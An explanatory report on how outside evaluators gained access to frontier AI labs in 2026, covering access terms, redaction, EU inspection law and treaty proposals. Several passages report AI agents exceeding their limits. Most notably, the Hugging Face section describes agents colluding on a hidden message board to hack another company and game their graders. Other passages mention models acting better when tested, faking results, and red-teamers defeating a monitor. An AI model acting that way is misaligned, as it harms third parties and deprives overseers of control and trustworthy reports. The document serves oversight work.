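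## Giving outside evaluators access to frontier AI labs

No treaty obliges frontier AI labs to admit inspectors, so the outsiders who examined their systems in 2026 did so on terms the labs had accepted. Chemical manufacturers had years to comment on inspection rules before the first visit, but AI labs negotiated terms with their evaluators, sometimes while the work was under way. Those terms changed several times within the year.

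### What a lab protects and what an evaluator needs

A lab's most valuable secret is usually its model weights. Other secrets include the architecture, which is the design of the network the weights belong to, and the training methods and data, which cover what material the lab used, in what order, and which behaviour it rewarded. Labs also hold their customers' conversations and documents.

| Secret | What a thief or rival would gain | Why an evaluator might want to see it |
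|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself | To study what happens inside the model |
| Architecture | Design ideas for a competing model | To interpret what happens inside the model |
| Training methods and data | Much of the recipe | To find out why a model misbehaves |
| Customer data | Other people's private business | To see how the model behaves in real use |

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sorts the company data it handles into four grades of sensitivity (METR, 2026). The highest grade covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Evaluators particularly need to know about incidents, and companies have reasons other than competition to hide them.

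Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is no longer enough. Companies use new models in-house, often long before release, and a model could do serious damage there. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave better during it, so Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal workings.

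An evaluator may ask for checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Other useful evidence includes training records, incident logs and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Lab staff can explain what the records mean and what is missing from them.

Evaluators' requests overlap with trade secrets more than a chemical inspector's do. Blinding software can check a herbicide for listed chemicals while hiding its other ingredients. No one has a similar list of what a dangerous model contains. An evaluator often has to explain why a model did something, and the explanation may lie in the training recipe. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.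 It wants outside investigators of the worst cases to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

Evaluators need only some of the information that labs want to keep secret. They can send questions to a model that stays on the lab's computers, so they seldom need their own copy of the weights. They can often study records of how the lab's own staff use a model instead of customer data. They have more difficulty doing without information about training methods, because no other evidence shows as directly what the lab taught the model to do.

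### A month with four developers

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought, and supplied unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.

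METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report that followed. METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make such a deployment very hard to stop.

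Any company could also leave the exercise without public notice at any point before it approved its disclosures. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results were bad, the public would have seen the same report about the other four. The exercise is therefore better evidence about the companies that stayed than about the industry.

METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the labs made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. OPCW inspectors also need cooperation from plant staff, but their right to return doesn't depend on the plant's goodwill.

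Later agreements were not always better. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored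 them.

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would work.

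OpenAI first planned to have the investigators on its premises for two days. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of a break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, they finally received a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

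To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If a tenth of the board's messages had come from agents whose transcripts were missing, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Like the material balance at a chemical plant, the check compares two records that should agree. But OpenAI supplied both records, so the check would not expose a company that had altered them consistently.

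The investigators could not themselves collect data from OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

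OpenAI could redact any unpublished information except the general scope and terms of the work. One redaction marked in the published report concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. Competitors and anyone trying to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face could learn something from those details.

Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Reuters reported that they stood by their findings but had taken into account, when editing, the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after a serious incident.

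### Promises and private negotiations

In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced a plan to have METR review these cases and a later one.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work temporarily inside a lab with access to its internal systems. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

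The AI Evaluator Forum published its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, and the number later passed 200. Under these conditions, no lab should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it or make its pay depend on what it finds. Each lab should use several evaluators with different expertise. Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose what access they had.

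Late that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document whose safety measures included independent evaluation. It did not specify how evaluators should conduct reviews, so the details were still left to private contracts.

The companies' private demands were stricter than their public promises. According to Reuters, on 5 October both labs were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that findings might reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they learned to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

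Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a company with broad redaction rights can remove a damaging fact without claiming the right to block the report.

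### The agreements of October and November

Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

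METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

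SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, started in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more access afterwards. Tiers like these let a company test a new evaluator's discretion before sharing more. They also give an evaluator that hopes for more access a reason not to upset the company.

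OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the individual terms:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
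- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have provisionally agreed on a further study of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.
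- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit because its main readers are the people whose work it examines. The table compares the other main arrangements whose terms were described in the most detail.

| | Scope | Duration | Interviews | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
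| METR with four developers | Risk from agents used inside the companies | One month | Companies answered a questionnaire | Companies could remove or anonymise anything unpublished | No company approval, but any company could leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Seven questions about one incident | Six days over three visits | Nine researchers | OpenAI could remove anything unpublished except scope and terms | Yes, after redaction |
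| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Under way since October | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto over findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about models working against their developers | Four months | Staff approved by OpenAI | Confidential evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on what staff say |
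| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks at first | Researchers provided by OpenAI | Confidential information | Nothing about models used only internally |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is clearly the broadest. It mainly leaves out model architecture, which may matter little for a study of incidents but more for a study of a model's internal workings. Apollo's terms are narrower, but they include a useful safeguard, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research describes this right as essential to the deal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It lets readers at least see which questions Apollo was unable to answer.

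### When staff know something the records don't show

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI provides what it calls an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can find the gap in the system's logs, it can report the failure without OpenAI's confirmation. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, readers may learn that Apollo heard something it could not use, but not that the monitoring had stopped.

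A reasonable argument for the rule is that an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But a right of reply would deal with this just as well, because OpenAI could publish its correction beside the claim and readers could judge both.

OpenAI also controls which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

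Suppose 100 people work on a model and five of them know about a serious problem. The evaluators learn of it if they speak to any of the five.

| How evaluators meet staff | Chance of hearing about the problem |
|---|---|
| They interview nine people chosen at random | 38% |
| The lab chooses nine people and avoids the five | 0% |
| Anyone may approach them privately, and each of the five has a 30% chance of doing so | 83% |
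| The company learns of each approach, which cuts that chance to 5% | 23% |

In this example, letting staff come forward privately is more useful than interviewing staff at random, but only if they feel safe doing it. METR asked for private staff interviews in a proposal to developers the day before Anthropic announced its tiers.

### The case for guarding against leaks

A frontier AI lab could lose more from a leak than a pesticide maker could. Reuters notes that the AI companies are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars. At that valuation, a stolen training method that cost a company 1 percent of its value would cost it $10 billion. In the earlier model of notice and access, the expected loss from one visit to a whole chemical plant was $1 million. To keep its expected loss from a visit that low, the lab would need to hold the chance of a leak to one in 10,000 or less.

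An evaluator who learns how to train a model better can't forget it, and several evaluators work with competing labs. A leak can also harm the public, because stolen weights or a version of a model without safeguards could help someone carry out an attack.

Small evaluators are also attractive targets for hackers. In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the AI-written software silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, stole a key for using public models, and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner partly because its normal work uses so much computing and because the credits were free, so the usage did not add to a bill.

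In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. METR had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included some from private models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR has seen no sign that the hackers discovered it or obtained any private data.

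Neither incident is known to have exposed a lab's secrets. In March, METR's internal barriers worked, since the researcher whose server was attacked held no lab secrets. The May incident is better evidence for the labs' case, because the barrier failed and the hackers seem not to have noticed. METR had careful rules at the time. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even among themselves. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

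Embedding evaluators in the lab can reduce this risk. If they work on the lab's computers, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, sensitive evidence can stay on the company's systems, much as OPCW inspectors can leave documents locked up at a plant. The main remaining worry is that evaluators will remember sensitive information they have seen.

The labs have discussed two ways to protect their secrets, according to Reuters. They could have employees watch the evaluators at work, or bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it very hard for staff to speak freely. A ban on working for competitors is more reasonable if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose comparisons between them.

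The fear of leaks should be kept in proportion, because a lab's own researchers know far more than its evaluators and can take jobs with competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar point about chemical plant employees. Preventing leaks is a good reason to require secure computers and limit file copying, but a weak reason to control which employees an evaluator may meet.

### Who chooses the examiner

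Critics of the OpenAI agreements object that OpenAI controls too much of its own examination. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluation team and the staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the agreements' terms support much of the criticism.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. An evaluator who hasn't seen a document will find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

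Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which employees discuss their work. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this would be roughly equivalent to a routine inspection, which compares a plant with its declaration.

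Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also argue that the new terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

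OpenAI said it had dismissed the three employees for breaking rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw them lose their jobs may be more cautious about sharing information with the next evaluator.

OpenAI responded to criticism of its agreements by telling NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to meet staff not on the approved list, and there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

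The dismissed researchers are right that Apollo will not have employee-like access to OpenAI, since an employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission. The evaluations could still be useful, because Apollo will see training records and unreleased models that outsiders could rarely examine before, and it can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the organisation try to verify or disprove each of a developer's safety claims. How much this can show depends on the claim. At OpenAI, Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. Finding a single attempt would disprove this claim, but proving it is much harder. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen records and find no attempt, they can be 95 percent confident that attempts occur in fewer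 than about one record in 1,000. Among a million records, that could still leave nearly 1,000 attempts. Even this limited assurance depends on random selection, so evaluators would lose it if OpenAI chose the records.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale's researchers thought the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. A report with that limitation openly stated would still be useful, provided readers don't mistake it for a finding of no problems.

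Evaluators have published unwelcome findings under voluntary agreements. After Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of one risk report, METR published a review of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and in October they reported new weaknesses in it. These cases show that labs sometimes allow unfavorable findings to be published, but not how often labs have kept worse ones secret, just as a lack of known leaks from the OPCW doesn't show that none occurred.

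The evaluators' independence is also in question. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share staff, board members and funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much of its money into AI safety. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, and OpenAI has chosen both organisations.

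METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. Donor funding makes an evaluator less dependent on the labs, but evaluators with the same donors and outlook may overlook the same things. The open letter calls for several evaluators with different views, which would help only if labs also chose some who don't share those donors and that outlook.

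A more direct remedy would be for someone other than the lab to choose the evaluators. In a challenge inspection, the OPCW's Director-General picks the team. A similar body for AI could keep a list of approved evaluators and assign them to labs. Labs could object to an individual with a conflict of interest, such as a competitor's former employee, but could not choose the evaluators they expected to be most lenient.

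### Levels of assurance

Because these terms vary so much, two reports labeled independent can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company (AAL-4).

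The scale describes how rigorous an audit is, not how safe the lab is. A lab could pass a low-level audit because it is safe or because the auditors saw too little to find a problem. The second explanation is less likely for a higher-level audit.

OpenAI's agreements appear to rank near the bottom of such a scale, because they cover selected systems or claims and the known terms are short. METR's work at Anthropic is broader and more continuous, but it still relies on access that Anthropic grants and could presumably withdraw. Longer access alone would not protect evaluators from deception. The Hugging Face investigators could compare messages with transcripts, but both came from OpenAI. To catch a company that falsifies its records, evaluators would need some evidence that the company can't alter, or a legal right to collect evidence before the company has time to alter it.

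## Inspecting an AI lab at short notice

Outsiders who examined frontier AI labs in late 2026 nearly always came by appointment or invitation. An inspector who arrived unannounced could catch a lab unprepared, but would have to act very quickly, because a lab can delete a file much faster than a factory can remove a drum of chemicals.

### Audits, embedded evaluators and surprise inspections

A scheduled audit works for checking things that change slowly, such as whether the lab has the safety procedures and staff it claims to have. But the lab knows the date and usually the questions, so a lab with something to hide has months to prepare.

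Embedded evaluators see more of a lab's ordinary work because they stay for weeks or months, but they need the lab's agreement to be there.

In a surprise inspection, the inspectors choose when to arrive and the lab is not allowed to refuse them. This is the best way to find what someone would hide before an announced visit, such as an unreported training run.

Current practice consists almost entirely of audits and embedded evaluations. Even the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was a series of arranged visits, and OpenAI supplied the records.

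An evaluator embedded in a lab can still make some checks with little warning. Nuclear inspectors already at a site can ask to enter another building at two hours' notice, and an embedded evaluator could ask for a record and see it within minutes. METR's staff may already be able to do this at Anthropic, but they have no legal right to stay if the company withdraws its permission.

### What the law allows

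The European Union has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a company that provides a general-purpose AI model. It can fine a company that fails to respond or gives misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also do this to investigate a risk to the whole EU, particularly after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to consult a board first, give reasons for its request and set a period for providing access, so the lab knows what the evaluators want before they get it.

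The access can go deeper than METR's access at Anthropic, which excludes model architecture. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for model weights, source code and the computers that host the model, with at least as much access as employees have. The Commission chooses any outside experts, after considering their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The lab can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice. This deals with a common complaint about the voluntary agreements, that labs choose their own examiners.

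The Commission can also make a lab switch off any logging that tracks the evaluators. This stops the lab from learning the test questions, but it also removes the record of what the evaluators looked at, which the lab would need if it later suspected a leak. A sealed log held by a third party would serve both sides better.

Article 78 requires the authorities and their experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A company harmed by a leak can in principle sue the EU for damages, but it can't sue the OPCW.

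EU law allows entry without warning under a recent addition to the AI Act. *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets officials enter business premises and inspect on site. They must inform the national authority beforehand, but need not tell the company the purpose until the inspection. The power is based on an EU product safety rule that covers unannounced inspections. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Office's new enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026.

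Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared an earlier draft of these powers with those in competition law, under which European Commission officials already make surprise visits to company offices to look for business records.

However, the power mainly covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. It is less clear whether officials could use it to investigate a model still in training. They also have no authority to enter the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic.

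The American state laws rely on reports and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a payments news service. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026.

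None of these duties lets an inspector enter a lab without warning. An incident report also covers only what the company has noticed and is willing to call an incident. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that labs will write one document for the law and another for real use, and points to the separate framework Anthropic wrote for California. Having two documents isn't a violation, but someone has to examine the lab's work to find out which one the lab follows.

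Dario Amodei outlined possible federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that labs would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Labs would also have to admit embedded evaluators. The principles Stanton lists would make voluntary access a legal duty, but they don't include unannounced entry.

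Proposals in Congress are similar in this respect. Under a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, licensed private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to the government at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, which combines independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power.

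Some legislators want verification to cover the speed of AI development too. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues called on the labs to agree on a framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify. They didn't explain how the third parties would verify it.

### Two proposals for a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than people until someone knows how to make it safe.

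The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

Inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously. They could use cameras, measure electricity, heat and network traffic, and re-run some of the operator's declared work to check that the declaration was true. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

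The draft adds challenge inspections for suspected sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by an executive council. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would receive more than 20 such inspections a year.

Scher and colleagues write that they modelled this on "Part IX" of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the words they quote come from Article IX. Part IX of the treaty's verification annex covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, and the procedure for challenge inspections is in Part X.

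The draft AI agreement reverses the chemical treaty's voting rule for inspections. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. The draft AI agreement requires consensus in favour, and its article on inspections doesn't exclude the accused. Since the council would begin with only the United States and China, each could block an inspection of its own data centres. *Article X*, a version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority, but on a council of two that would still take both votes.

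Blocking an inspection could make a dispute more dangerous, so a government should be able to inspect a suspected site before anyone considers attacking it. The draft treaty encourages whistleblowers by voiding their nondisclosure agreements and offering them asylum, so one country might get good evidence of a secret project in the other. If the accused country then blocked an inspection, the accuser could turn to sanctions or, as a last resort, to the sabotage and military strikes that the draft permits.

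Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University suggest a new organisation that would rely mainly on remote monitoring. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with measurements that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit when something looked unusual or a state asked them to, and make routine visits to the most important facilities.

The most useful part of the plan is an automatic trigger. Unusual computing activity would start a challenge inspection without any state making an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want this because states are reluctant to accuse a suspect with a powerful protector. It would also spare states the other risks of accusing another, such as retaliation.

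| | Chemical treaty | Draft superintelligence agreement | Uppsala plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can start a challenge inspection | A member's request | A party's request, or the technical body's analysis | A computing anomaly or a state's request |
| Who can stop it | Three-quarters of the Council | Any council member | Undecided |
| Deadline for entry | Up to 108 hours after inspectors land | 24 hours after the council's decision | Undecided |
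| Yearly limit | None | 20 per country | Undecided |

### Objections to these inspections

Governments may not want foreigners in a data centre that also serves their armed forces or intelligence agencies. The draft agreement would let sensitive facilities use more automated checks and admit fewer people. This concession is reasonable, but it gives a violator a reason to put its secret project in a military building. In the British trials for the chemical treaty, no building proved too sensitive to allow some form of access, so a sensitive site should still have to offer a convincing check.

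A country can inspect its own labs without raising sovereignty concerns. The EU's power of unannounced entry needs no treaty, and Congress could create a similar power in the US, subject to the constitutional rules on searches. But domestic inspectors would reassure other countries less than international inspectors would, particularly if a government were helping its labs to cheat.

Espionage is a more serious concern. Under the draft, inspectors may pass only relevant information to the council, but another paragraph requires the agreement's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, unfiltered. An American lab would have to assume that Chinese intelligence could read whatever the inspectors wrote down, and a Chinese lab would have to assume the same about American intelligence. Inspectors could reduce this risk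 by leaving the records at the site and sending away only their findings.

Remote monitoring would need fewer visitors, but Scher and colleagues doubt that existing technology is secure enough to stop chip owners from bypassing it. They expect that, until the technology improved, either inspectors would have to be present or the chips would have to stay off.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Labs could therefore hire away the best inspectors, who would take their knowledge of other labs with them. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it caps employment at seven years.

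Paying 100 AI inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, roughly the OPCW's whole budget. Labs worth hundreds of billions of dollars could cover that through a levy, provided the money went to the inspectorate and didn't depend on its findings. The inspectorate might also need fewer than 100 experts, because counting chips and reading electricity meters doesn't require a leading AI researcher. Specialists could join when inspectors had to interpret code.

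Suppose a system checks 500 data centres every day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 checks. It would produce about 183 false alarms a year. If all the sites were in one country, these would use up the draft's limit of 20 inspections in 40 days. A violator could also use up the limit on purpose by creating harmless anomalies elsewhere.

Inspectors should therefore respond to an alarm by first questioning the operator. If they could resolve 95 percent of the false alarms by checking records remotely, only about nine a year would lead to a visit. But the operator would have to preserve its records while answering, since otherwise the question could warn it to destroy them.

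Inspection rules would also need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work, but that AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months. A treaty could establish the right of access and let a technical body update the inspection methods.

### Why records matter more than speed

Surprise achieves little without good records, as the earlier model of notice and access, p = exp(−t/T) × a × d, shows. Suppose digital evidence lasts about two hours (T = 2), and inspectors give 12 hours' notice (t = 12), can reach 80 percent of the site (a = 0.8), and recognise half of the evidence they see (d = 0.5). The chance that one visit detects a violation (p) is then about 0.1 percent. Even with three visits, the chance is only about 0.3 percent.

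The table compares this with a lab that has to keep its records, so that evidence lasts about 30 days (T = 720).

| Notice | Detection if evidence lasts 2 hours | Detection if evidence lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 35% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 15% | 40% |
| 12 hours | 0.1% | 39% |
| 24 hours | Less than 0.001% | 39% |
| 120 hours | Practically zero | 34% |

Cutting the notice period from 12 hours to two would raise the chance of detection from 0.1 percent to 15 percent. Requiring the lab to keep its records would raise it to 39 percent, even with 12 hours' notice. Inspectors would have to arrive within two minutes to have the same chance without that requirement.

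A duty to keep records helps only if the lab can't rewrite them. One solution is to link the entries in a log with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. In practice, nobody can find a different text that gives the same code. The computer calculates a code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

code(n) = H(code(n − 1), entry(n))

Changing an entry in the log changes every later code. The lab could send its latest code to an outside body once an hour, which would reveal nothing about the lab's work. Inspectors could later check that the log still produced the same codes, so the lab could alter only the entries made since it last sent a code without being detected.

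This proves that nobody has changed the log since, but the lab could have entered false information. Inspectors therefore need evidence from outside the log, some of it physical.

An operator can't quickly hide a data centre's thousands of chips, the cables between them or the cooling equipment. The electricity company has its own meter readings, and suppliers have invoices for the hardware. From this evidence, inspectors can tell how much computing a site could do and roughly how heavily it was used, but much less about what the chips were calculating.

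The cables between chips are one clue to whether a data centre is training models or only running them. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could therefore restrict a data centre to running existing models. But reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from running, because a model spends much of its training producing answers.

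Breaking some rules would leave almost no physical evidence. Amodei wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve its successors, and Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. An electricity meter can't show whether a model is answering customers or designing the next one. Only records of the tasks the model received could show that a lab had broken the rule.

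### Unexplained activity at a data centre

This invented case uses the draft agreement's limits on training and its 24-hour deadline for entry. A data centre's operator has declared 20,000 chips. The site's log lists 12,000 of them as serving customers and 8,000 as idle, but the site is using 8 megawatts more power than that workload would need. If a busy chip and its cooling use 1 kilowatt more than an idle one, all 8,000 chips logged as idle may be working.

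Suppose 8,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's theoretical speed. Together they would pass 10^22 operations, the limit above which training needs approval, in 52 minutes, and reach the banned level of 10^24 in 87 hours. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the banned level, which shows why the draft treaty doesn't require monitoring of very small clusters.

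| Hours after the activity starts | Event |
|---|---|
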